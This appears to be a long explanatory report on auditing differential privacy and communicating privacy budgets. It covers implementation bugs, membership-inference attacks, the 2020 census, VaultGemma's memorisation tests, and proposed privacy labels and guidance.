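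*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) can audit a model that already exists, because it doesn't require randomly choosing which examples are trained on. That random assignment is what makes the other audits valid. Without it, members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to training. If the non-members are all newer documents, for example, an attacker can tell them apart by date, and the audit has to avoid counting this as a leak.

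### Faulty implementations

An audit can prove that a privacy claim is false, which has made audits useful for finding bugs. A failed attack doesn't prove that the mechanism is private, though, because a better attack might succeed.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tests a one-run audit on a faulty implementation of DP-SGD, which trains on noisy gradients. Correct DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a norm of C and then averages, so with a batch of 256 one example can move the average by at most C/256. The faulty version divides each gradient by 256 before clipping, so one example can move the result by as much as C, while the noise is still scaled for a change of C/256. The audit detected the violation at every privacy setting in the experiment, whereas an earlier one-run method detected it only when the claimed ε was small.

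*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) finds that one function in Synthcity, an open-source package for generating synthetic data, computes a Laplace noise scale of zero when two of its settings are equal, so it releases the true value. The same study found an accounting tool that used 1/δ where the formula calls for ln(1/δ). That bug overstates the privacy loss, so it leaked no data, but a data holder relying on the tool would have added far too much noise.

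#### The divisor in DP-SGD

Wang and colleagues found a subtler problem. Privacy accounting for DP-SGD assumes that each step releases a noisy sum of gradients. Real software also divides this sum by a batch size, which may depend on the number of records in the dataset. If so, adding Ana's record changes the divisor and rescales the noise in every parameter. Adding her record to a dataset of four images shrinks the noise by a fifth. In a model with 26,000 parameters, the attacker has 26,000 samples of the noise and can measure its spread to within half a percent, which is enough to detect Ana's record without looking at her gradient.

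Wang and colleagues audited four published training methods, three of them built on Opacus, Meta's library for private training. In 10,000 trials per result, all four methods leaked more than claimed. However, the datasets had only four or five images because this kind of audit takes too much computation on large ones, and for most of the methods the theoretical gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

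With 60,000 images and 1.5 million parameters, the change in the noise still gives an attacker who sees every update a μ of about 0.03 per step. Over 2,000 steps this composes to about 1.3, not far below the μ of the entire CIFAR-10 run. Dividing by a fixed number that does not depend on the data fixes the problem.

Recent versions of Opacus divide by the expected batch size rounded down, which can be worse. With 1% sampling, the divisor is 999 for 99,999 records and 1,000 for 100,000. That one record changes the noise by a tenth of a percent, enough for a model with 1.5 million parameters to leak a μ of about 1.7 at every step. This happens only when adding or removing one record changes the rounded value. An earlier audit by Tudor Cebere and colleagues measured a leakage of about 2.5 on small datasets where the accountant in Opacus reported 1.2.

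#### Floating-point numbers

The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes that the noise can be any real number, but computers store a limited set of numbers. In 2012 Ilya Mironov examined common Laplace samplers in several programming languages. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) summarises his finding that the samplers' output had "holes", numbers they could never produce. The holes fall in different places for neighbouring datasets, so some published values are possible with only one of them.

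*Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) formally proves the failure for a textbook sampler that uses 16-bit numbers, where the true value is either 0 or 1. The sampler starts from one of 2,048 equally likely random numbers, so it can produce at most 2,048 different amounts of noise. None is exactly −1; the nearest are about −0.999 and −1.002. A true value of 1 can therefore never be published as exactly 0, but a true value of 0 is published as 0 about once in 2,048 releases. Anyone who sees a published 0 knows for certain that the true value is 0, although the nominal guarantee is a pure ε of 1.

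Ordinary software uses 64-bit numbers, which are much more finely spaced but still have gaps between them. Gaussian noise has the same weakness. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) demonstrated attacks on the Gaussian samplers in NumPy, PyTorch and Go, which some open-source privacy libraries used.

One common repair is to draw the noise from a discrete distribution and round the result to a fixed grid. According to *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022), Google's libraries do this, but it introduces a small δ, so their Laplace noise no longer gives a strictly pure guarantee. *Are We There Yet?* found that discrete samplers, including one in a Google library, take longer to draw some amounts of noise than others, so an attacker who can time the release learns something about the noise. Rounding errors can also let one record change a total by more than it would in exact arithmetic,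 so the fixes proposed in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) include adding up integers instead of floating-point numbers.

An audit that only checks whether the output exceeds a threshold would almost certainly miss this kind of flaw, because the flaw barely changes the probability that the output exceeds the threshold. Finding such flaws requires checking the code.

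### Attackers who know less

Most real attackers don't know every other record, so their odds of success are much lower. In Ana's count, Laplace noise at ε = 8 hides almost nothing from a strong adversary, who guesses right about 99% of the time. Another attacker knows that 100 other people would have answered yes, but knows only that each had a one-half chance of taking part. The number of other yeses is then uncertain by about 5 in either direction, and this attacker's best guess about Ana is right 54% of the time.

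Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, define practical membership privacy. The attacker has a list of 2n people and knows that half of them are in the data, but not which half. A parameter in the definition limits this attacker's success in the same way that ε limits a strong adversary's. They calculated this parameter for several simulated datasets.

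| Mechanism and data | Worst-case ε | Practical parameter | Highest success rate for the practical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism, 6 records drawn from 12 candidates, 2 of the candidates extreme outliers | 10 | 0.123 | 53% |
| Exponential mechanism, 6 ordinary records | 28.5 | 2.14 | 89% |
| Gaussian mechanism, mean of 100 records, δ = 0.01 | above 10 | below 0.9 | about 71% |

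The first row is impressive because a pure guarantee at ε = 10 puts no useful limit on attack success. The second is less impressive because an attacker who is right 89% of the time can still do harm. The exponential-mechanism datasets are tiny because computation time grows exponentially with dataset size, and Lowy and colleagues expect larger datasets to be better protected. They also conclude that a data holder can use a larger ε when the records resemble one another.

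Lowy and colleagues don't recommend this as a replacement for differential privacy, and Ana's example shows why. The 54% comes almost entirely from the attacker's ignorance, and would be the same if the data holder published the exact count. But if the data holder later published an exact count of everyone except Ana, subtracting it from the first count would reveal her answer. Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that later releases can reduce the attacker's uncertainty, so their guarantee does not add up across releases as a privacy budget does. They also prove that some mechanisms satisfy their definition but have no finite ε.

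#### The genomics challenge

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a contest in 2025 in which teams attacked models trained on genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that did best against the unprotected models and those with ε = 200. Four clients each trained a model to predict soybean seed colour from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker controlled the central server, could query the models, and knew which records belonged to one colluding client. The attacker had to identify which client, if any, had used each of 73 records. Random assignment would get about 26% right.

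De Carvalho Bertoli trained a second model to combine seven simple attacks with the first model's error on each record. For the colluding client, whose 13 members were known, De Carvalho Bertoli also measured how many members the attack could find with at most one false alarm among 103 non-members. The table compares this with a simplified version of LiRA, a leading attack that looks for records on which the model does unusually well.

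| Training | Records assigned correctly, out of 73 | Members found by the combined attack, out of 13 | Members found by simplified LiRA, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 39 | 6 | 12 |
| ε = 200 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| ε = 10 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The samples are small. At ε = 200, the lead over the next-best entry in the contest was not statistically significant. Finding none of 13 members is compatible with a true-positive rate of up to about 20%, so the zeros at ε = 10 do not prove that an attack can't work.

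The protection at ε = 10 may also have made the model less accurate. In a separate simulation of the same task, accuracy after 50 rounds was about 93% without privacy, 80% to 85% at ε = 200, and 16% to 47% at ε = 10. Guessing gets about 25%. A model that has learned little can leak little, so its resistance to attack is no evidence that a model that works at ε = 10 would also resist. The contest also trained the models for 100 passes over very few records, which made them more likely to memorise their data and easier to attack.

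#### Realistic conditions for the attack

Jebreel and colleagues ask whether published attacks would work against a model that someone might deploy. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They required that the model not be badly overfitted, that its accuracy be within 5% of the best available, that the attacker's "member" guesses be reliable, and that the attack not need too much computation.

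No attack met all four conditions. Of the 37 combinations with enough information, 27 attacked a model whose accuracy was more than 10 points higher on its training data than on new data. Only 12 of 50 attacked a competitive model. Sixteen of the 61 combinations gave reliable guesses, and 8 of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation. LiRA, for example, needs between 32 and 256 extra models trained on similar data.

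The cost condition is the weakest part of this case, because a newer attack in the same review needs only one to four extra models and training gets cheaper over time. The 24 combinations that lacked the figures needed to check for overfitting are also hard to interpret. The review shows that researchers have mostly tested attacks in favourable conditions, but not that attacks fail in unfavourable ones.

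The review does not cover large language models. Jebreel and colleagues cite earlier findings that membership attacks do barely better than guessing against very large models trained on broad data. But they acknowledge that generative models memorise and leak training data, and plan to study them separately. Lowy and colleagues mention an earlier attack that extracted individual training examples from a language model by querying it.

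Engineers sometimes train language models with so little noise that the formal bound is useless. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) adapts Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with noise at 1/256 of the clipping threshold to match the quality of ordinary training. If each example takes part five times, μ is √5 × 256, or about 572. A bound that large allows even a near-perfect attack, so any evidence that the model protects its data has to come from tests with canaries.

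### The dispute over large ε

Some researchers think practical attacks are weak enough to justify a large ε, or no noise at all. Jebreel and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from differential privacy "disproportionate and unwarranted", noting that a loss of even 1% can matter in diagnosing rare diseases. They would rather prevent overfitting, train on a sample of the population, or replace the few risky values in the data. Leemann and colleagues argue that the definition protects against situations that may never arise, such as an attacker who chooses the rest of the dataset, or a target unlike anyone else in it. They note that models with ε above 5,000 still resist membership attacks to some extent.

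The opposing argument is that one attack's failure is weak evidence that the next will fail. In the NIST contest, at ε = 200, simplified LiRA found none of the 13 members at the strict false-alarm limit, while the combined attack found four of them in the same model. Someone who had tested the model only with simplified LiRA might have declared it safe.

Averages can also hide a small group of people who are badly exposed. In Jebreel and colleagues' table, LiRA identifies only 2.2% of members of an unprotected CIFAR-10 model, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. This would be a serious leak even though the attack's overall accuracy could be close to 50%. If only one candidate in ten is a member, more than 99% of the candidates it flags are still members.

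The work of Modi and colleagues shows how easily a measured ε can diverge from a proven one. Their method periodically drops the most unusual training examples, identified by signs such as a large gradient or a surprising label. The canary images planted in standard audits are unusual by design, so the method tends to drop them before the model can memorise them. In some cases the measured ε fell to about zero, with little loss of accuracy, while the proven ε stayed the same. Modi and colleagues say that the method may really be more private than anyone can prove, or that the audits may be testing for the wrong thing. They call the measured ε a "moving target" that will change as auditors invent new tests.

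Part of this dispute comes from reading ε as if the guarantee were pure. Lowy and colleagues call guarantees with ε of 7 or more "essentially vacuous", because a pure guarantee at that level allows an attacker to be right 99.9% of the time. But a Gaussian mechanism at (7, 10^-5) limits even the strong adversary to about 77%. The CIFAR-10 run with a published ε of 8 would allow a true-positive rate of at most 0.35% at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, about a sixth of what LiRA achieved against the unprotected model. So some of the resistance they set out to explain already follows from the bound, and holds against the strong adversary and against attacks not yet invented.

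This supports using ε = 8 in Gaussian training more strongly than any number of failed attacks. It does not apply at ε = 200, where a Gaussian mechanism has a μ of about 16 and a strong adversary would almost never be wrong. A data holder at that level relies entirely on the attacker knowing too little, and has to judge how long that will last.

### When the bound does not apply as read

Even with a correct proof and correct software, a privacy guarantee can protect people less than a reader expects if their records are related. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with a genetic condition, using Laplace noise at ε = 1, and four of the patients are a family who either all have the condition or all lack it. An attacker who knows this, and knows every other patient's status, has to distinguish two counts that differ by 4 instead of 1. The likelihood ratio can reach e^4, about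 55, so a 50% belief that a given family member has the condition can rise to 98%, compared with the 73% that ε = 1 suggests.

The guarantee still holds for each person's own record. To limit what the count reveals about the whole family, the hospital would have to treat the household as one unit and use four times as much noise. De Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, separates the confidentiality of collected data, which differential privacy and data protection law cover, from inferences about a person that can be made without their record. Learning about Ada from Byron's record is an inference of this kind.

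The other common gap comes from how software picks its batches. Standard accountants assume independent random sampling, but many training programs shuffle the dataset and work through it in order, which is easier to implement and often performs better. Modi and colleagues describe a common practice of still reporting the ε for random sampling, using the batch size divided by the dataset size as the sampling rate.

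Shuffling the training data can expose more members than sampling each example independently. In a single pass with almost no noise, independent sampling gives each example about a 37% chance of never being used, so even an attacker who sees every step can be sure of identifying only about 63% of members. Shuffling uses every example exactly once, so the same attacker identifies them all. Wang and colleagues credit Lynn Chua and others with reporting that real implementations shuffle the data but calculate their guarantees as if they sampled independently, and with working out separate guarantees for shuffled training.

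Modi and colleagues list De and colleagues' image-classification paper, the source of the CIFAR-10 run, among those that report such a bound. The μ of 1.57 and the attack limits that follow from it assume independent sampling, so if the run shuffled its data, they are estimates and not proven limits. Modi and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiments by sampling at random, as the accountant assumes.

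## How privacy budgets are published and understood

Organisations that disclose a privacy budget usually publish ε, often with a δ, without saying what kind of record the budget covers or what noise was added, though these details can matter more than the value of ε.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau protected the main 2020 census tables with an algorithm called TopDown, which adds Gaussian-type noise to counts at every geographic level from nation to block. In June 2021 the Bureau announced a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting tables, made up of 17.14 for counts of people and 2.47 for counts of housing units, at δ = 10^-10. Taken alone, the guarantee for counts of people would not rule out an attacker who is wrong only about once in 28 million guesses.

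Gomez and colleagues repeated Su and colleagues' analysis of TopDown's guarantee using a later budget allocation, from August 2022, and found μ = 2.702. Their calculation took a few seconds on a laptop, whereas the earlier code needed more than nine hours on 96 virtual processors. For plain Gaussian noise, a μ of 2.702 means an ε of about 20.3 at δ = 10^-10 and about 14.6 at δ = 10^-5, so the census figure is large partly because its δ is so small.

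The guarantee is still weak against a strong adversary. If a person's record is equally likely to be in the dataset or not, the best attack is correct 91% of the time, compared with 78% for the CIFAR-10 run. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it can identify up to 65% of members.

Those limits cover all the tables together. Kifer and colleagues stress that the census guarantee also supports finer statements about particular kinds of inference, and that people are wrong to treat it as one coarse number. The squares of μ add under Gaussian noise, so if an attacker's question depends only on tables that used a quarter of the budget, μ for that question is 1.35 and the limit at even odds falls to 75%.

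### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that it trained entirely with DP-SGD, in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps with an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614.

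That pair alone allows an advantage of up to 0.76. A plain Gaussian release with the same pair has a μ of about 0.33 and an advantage of 0.13. Neither figure describes the training run well, because the run's noise multiplier is far below the level at which μ fits DP-SGD closely.

The training settings give a better estimate. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence would enter about four batches. The sampling rate, noise and number of steps then limit an attacker's advantage to about 0.02. The technical report omits the number of sequences, but if δ is one over that number, there are about 9 billion and the limit is about 0.03. An attacker who watched every training step and started at even odds would then correctly guess whether a given sequence was included at most 52% of the time.

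A guarantee for each sequence gives weaker protection to a document or person whose text appears in several. Google packed documents into sequences, so a long document may be split across many of them. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and it counts repeated sequences as separate units. By the usual group rule, a text in seven sequences has a guarantee of only ε = 14. Calculating from the training settings again gives a tighter limit on the attacker's advantage, between 0.17 and 0.24. For a text in 100 sequences, the same settings imply a μ of about 5, and the best attack would almost always succeed.

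Google tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50. It found no matches, even allowing for small differences. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) repeated the test on text that models are more likely to memorise. It used about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and have only one continuation there.

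| Model | Passages completed exactly | Passages completed with up to 10% of tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma exactly completed about 30% fewer passages than either the Llama model of the same size or the Gemma 2 model trained with a similar recipe. With five attempts per passage, its exact-completion rate rose to 9.8%. Diwan and colleagues can't tell how often each passage occurred in Google's data, and popular text may occur thousands of times. Their result is compatible with Google's, because a guarantee for one sequence provides little assurance about text that appears in hundreds of sequences.

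Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 short prompts, such as a common first name followed by a request for a phone number. Two answers matched details of real people that were public on the web. The researchers do not treat these matches as calibrated evidence of memorisation, and a common name can match a real person by chance.

Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page lists the sequence-level guarantee under the heading "Helps ensure privacy compliance". Privacy law generally protects people, however, so anyone relying on the model for compliance would need to know how many sequences contain one person's data. Protecting all of a user's data together would have required more noise or less data from each user. Sequence-level protection already lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, to 39%, compared with 61% for an ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size.

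### Whose day, whose device

Google's Community Mobility Reports tracked visits to shops, parks and workplaces during the Covid-19 pandemic. Google added Laplace noise to the counts and published a pure guarantee of ε = 2.64 per user per day. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* cites these reports as an example of a privacy unit with a time component.

For one day, ε = 2.64 means that an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 93% of the time. Over a week the budgets add up to 18.5. If the mechanism used its full budget, an attacker could guess whether somebody followed the same routine all week and be right 99.9% of the time by taking a majority of seven daily guesses. The daily ε is close to VaultGemma's ε of 2, but it covers everything a person did in a day, while VaultGemma's covers a page or two of text.

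Some organisations protect single actions, such as one click or one shared link, but choose the noise level to meet a guarantee for users. In one release that *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes, the data holder set the noise so that 99% of users had a stated user-level ε, and the most active 1% had less protection. One person's protection then depends on how active other users are. Suppose the target is ε = 1 and 99% of users take at most 100 actions, so each action gets ε = 0.01. If many nearly inactive users join, the cut-off might fall to 50 actions, which would double the ε per action to 0.02. Someone with 100 actions would then go from ε = 1 to ε = 2, even though their own activity had not changed.

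Even specialists misread the unit of protection. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a published dataset of people's movements that didn't clearly state what it protected. Other researchers concluded that the guarantee was weaker than its authors claimed, and the authors had to publish a clarification. An engineer interviewed for the paper wanted companies to state the unit because some claim user-level protection when "what we actually mean is device-level DP". For someone with a phone, a tablet and a laptop, the user-level ε would then be three times the stated value.

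### What the guidance asks for

The international standard ISO/IEC 20889, published in 2018, covers methods for removing identities from data. According to the guide that accompanies the deployment registry of OpenDP, an open-source software project, the standard defines only pure ε but includes Gaussian noise among its mechanisms. Gaussian noise has no finite pure ε, so a data holder who used it could not state the guarantee using the standard's definition.

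In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) describe several variants of differential privacy and note that all of them convert to an (ε, δ) pair. They warn against comparing ε values directly when δ or the unit of privacy differs. They also report a consensus that ε ≤ 1 is conservative and gives strong protection in most cases, while many deployments use values up to 20.

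In March 2025, NIST replaced the draft with a final version by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). One of them, Gary Howarth, told NIST that the changes made the language more precise and that "there is no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), by Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues, is a more detailed guide for machine-learning engineers. It asks authors to report an (ε, δ) pair with the unit, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the accountant and its assumptions, and whether the budget includes tuning. It classes ε up to 1 as strong and up to 10 as reasonable, a scale that many papers now use to justify ε = 8. Calling ε = 8 reasonable is defensible for Gaussian training at δ = 10^-5, but not for a Laplace release.

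Registries collect the budgets of existing deployments. Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed an "Epsilon Registry" after interviewing people from seven organisations in 2016, and OpenDP's registry is one of several attempts to build it. Dibia and colleagues find that OpenDP's registry records the privacy parameters of real deployments but does not always label the privacy unit, which may appear under a field called "scope". Without a clear unit, readers can't compare an entry's budget with any other.

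### A proposed privacy label

Dibia and colleagues want a standard label for differential privacy, like the nutrition label on food. Between May and August 2024 they interviewed 12 experts, with an average of 7.5 years in the field, about what it should contain. Every expert wanted the privacy parameters on it. Seven said people often overlook the privacy unit, and seven wanted it in the label's top layer, which is meant for everyone. Technical readers could open a second layer with details such as the mechanism.

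The experts agreed less about which values of ε are good. Five considered ε up to 4 common or ideal, two accepted values up to 10, and one accepted up to 20 for data with many attributes. One of the first five called the privacy parameters "close to useless" in practice because the values end up so large.

Some of the advice on δ is unsafe. One expert suggested 1/√n, where n is the number of people, and the paper's summary of typical values includes it. For a million people, that gives δ = 0.001, which would permit publishing the full records of about 1,000 people chosen at random. Another suggestion, 1/(n log n), gives about 7 × 10^-8 for the same dataset, which fits the usual conventions.

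A few of the experts' suggestions concern attack success directly. The experts treat false-positive rates between 1% and 10% as normal, and at those rates they count a true-positive rate of 10% to 30% as strong protection and 40% to 70% as meaningful protection. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the CIFAR-10 run allows a true-positive rate of at most 47%, which is in the meaningful range, and the census at μ = 2.702 allows up to 85%, which is above it. For plain Gaussian noise at δ = 10^-5, the upper end of "strong" corresponds to an ε of about 5, and the upper end of "meaningful" to about 11. The latter is close to the rule of thumb that ε should stay below 10, but the attack-success ranges would also work for Laplace noise, where the rule of thumb fails.

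Three of the four experts who placed the mechanism on the proposed label put it in the second layer, as did the only expert who placed the attack-based interpretation. Someone who reads only the top layer therefore could not tell a Laplace count at ε = 8 from the CIFAR-10 run, which leaks far less. Dibia and colleagues built a prototype with figures from Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, but have not yet tested it on users.

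The guidance and proposals ask for different forms of the budget.

| Source | Form of the budget | Advice on its size |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 20889 | Pure ε | None |
| *How to DP-fy ML* | (ε, δ), with unit and accounting details | Up to 1 strong, up to 10 reasonable |
| Near and Darais | Several variants, convertible to (ε, δ), with unit | Up to 1 conservative |
| OpenDP's registry | Whatever each deployment disclosed | None |
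| Dibia and colleagues | ε, δ and unit, with other measures as extra detail | Experts' range of 0.001 to 20 |
| Gomez and colleagues | μ, or the fullest guarantee available where μ fits badly | Conversions from familiar pairs |

None of them calls for every data holder to provide the whole trade-off curve, though the software that computes ε for a training run can usually produce the curve with no extra work.

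### What people understand

Most studies of comprehension test people who might contribute their data. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues surveyed 963 people for *What Are the Chances?* (2023), using a scenario in which an employee decides whether to share information. They compared three explanations of ε against an existing description that omitted it. Two of the explanations, one in words and one with a picture, gave the odds as how many of 100 possible outputs would lead someone to believe a certain thing about the employee if the employee took part, and how many would if the employee did not. The third showed examples of noisy outputs.

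The odds worked better than the sample outputs or the existing description. The study measured whether people understood the risk, whether they felt they understood it, and whether they felt able to decide. People who received information about ε were also more willing to share their data than those who read the existing description, and their willingness fell as the protection got weaker. This is good evidence that people can use a privacy budget when it is explained to them, even if they would not understand the bare number. The decisions were hypothetical, though, and people may choose differently when their own data is at stake.

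In *Am I Private and If So, How Many?* (2022), Daniel Franzen and colleagues found less benefit. They based numerical privacy notices on formats that doctors use to explain medical risks, and tested them on 343 people recruited online. Participants understood the numerical notices about as well as the usual verbal one, but felt less confident about them. Those who were weak with numbers were overconfident with several of the notices, including the verbal one, and so might not look for the help they needed. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different formats and comparisons. Together they suggest that the wording matters a great deal.

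Other approaches also have mixed results. Dibia and colleagues cite research in which illustrations and animations improved understanding, and a study in which metaphors, such as a blurred photograph, helped some people and misled others. A blurred photograph suggests that each record becomes vague, whereas a mechanism like TopDown adds noise to totals.

The odds format works for the budgets above because its two numbers are an attack's false-positive and true-positive rates. The table assumes a strong adversary who, at even odds, makes the guess most likely to be right.

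| Release and unit | "Member" guesses per 100 releases without the record | "Member" guesses per 100 releases with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's count, Laplace noise at ε = 1, one person | 30 | 70 |
| Mobility reports, one person's day, at most | 7 | 93 |
| 2020 census at μ = 2.702, one person | 9 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 run, one image | 22 | 78 |
| VaultGemma, one sequence, at most | 48 | 52 |
| VaultGemma, text in seven sequences, at most | 38 | 62 |

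Ranking by the published ε values would give a different order from the table's. The CIFAR-10 run has an ε of 8 and the mobility reports have an ε of 2.64, yet the run's guarantee allows an attacker less success. The table compares worst cases, and the mobility reports may leak less than their guarantee allows.

### Regulators, engineers and data subjects

Gomez and colleagues argue that μ suits regulators, who need a single number that ranks mechanisms correctly and lets them work out the risk of an attack. A limit on ε would serve them badly. For example, a regulator who capped ε at 10 for every release would reject the census tables, whose ε is about 20, and accept a single count with Laplace noise at ε = 8. Yet the best attack has a larger advantage on the count (0.98) than on the census tables (0.82).

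A cap on μ would handle this pair correctly, but it would suit randomised response poorly and could not cover mechanisms that can fail outright. A cap on the true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate would work for every kind of noise. Whichever figure a regulator chooses, the rule must also specify the unit of protection. Otherwise a data holder could comply by protecting a smaller unit, such as a single record instead of all of a person's records.

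People who apply such rules may not know the theory. Privacy risks compound over repeated releases, as they did for Ana's 100 counts. But Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a software vendor's guide to the final NIST guidelines, states that differential privacy can handle repeated releases "without compounding privacy risks". A compliance officer who relied on it could approve one small release after another with no limit on the total privacy loss.

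Engineers need enough detail to check a privacy claim and compare two training runs, and an (ε, δ) pair or μ alone doesn't always provide it. They can compute the privacy curve themselves from the noise multiplier, sampling rate, number of steps, sampling method and definition of neighbours. VaultGemma's developers published nearly all of this but left out the number of sequences, an omission that a standard template would catch. ε also has the advantage of familiarity. Engineers who budget queries work with it daily, and one expert called it a "Rosetta Stone" for the different versions of differential privacy.

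Data subjects have little use for any of the parameters, although eight of the ten experts who gave Dibia and colleagues an opinion considered ε at least somewhat important for the public. Only one of three thought the same of δ. The privacy unit is easier to explain because a phrase like "one day of your location history" needs no mathematics, and six of eight experts considered it very important for the public. Publishers can then use odds to explain what changes when someone joins the dataset. They should state which attacker the odds assume, because most people will never face someone who knows every other record.

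Near and Darais suggest certification by an expert body, which would check the parameters, the unit and the software. The public would then only need to recognise the body's mark. Whoever writes the certification standard would still have to settle the questions about ε, δ and the unit on which the 12 experts disagreed.
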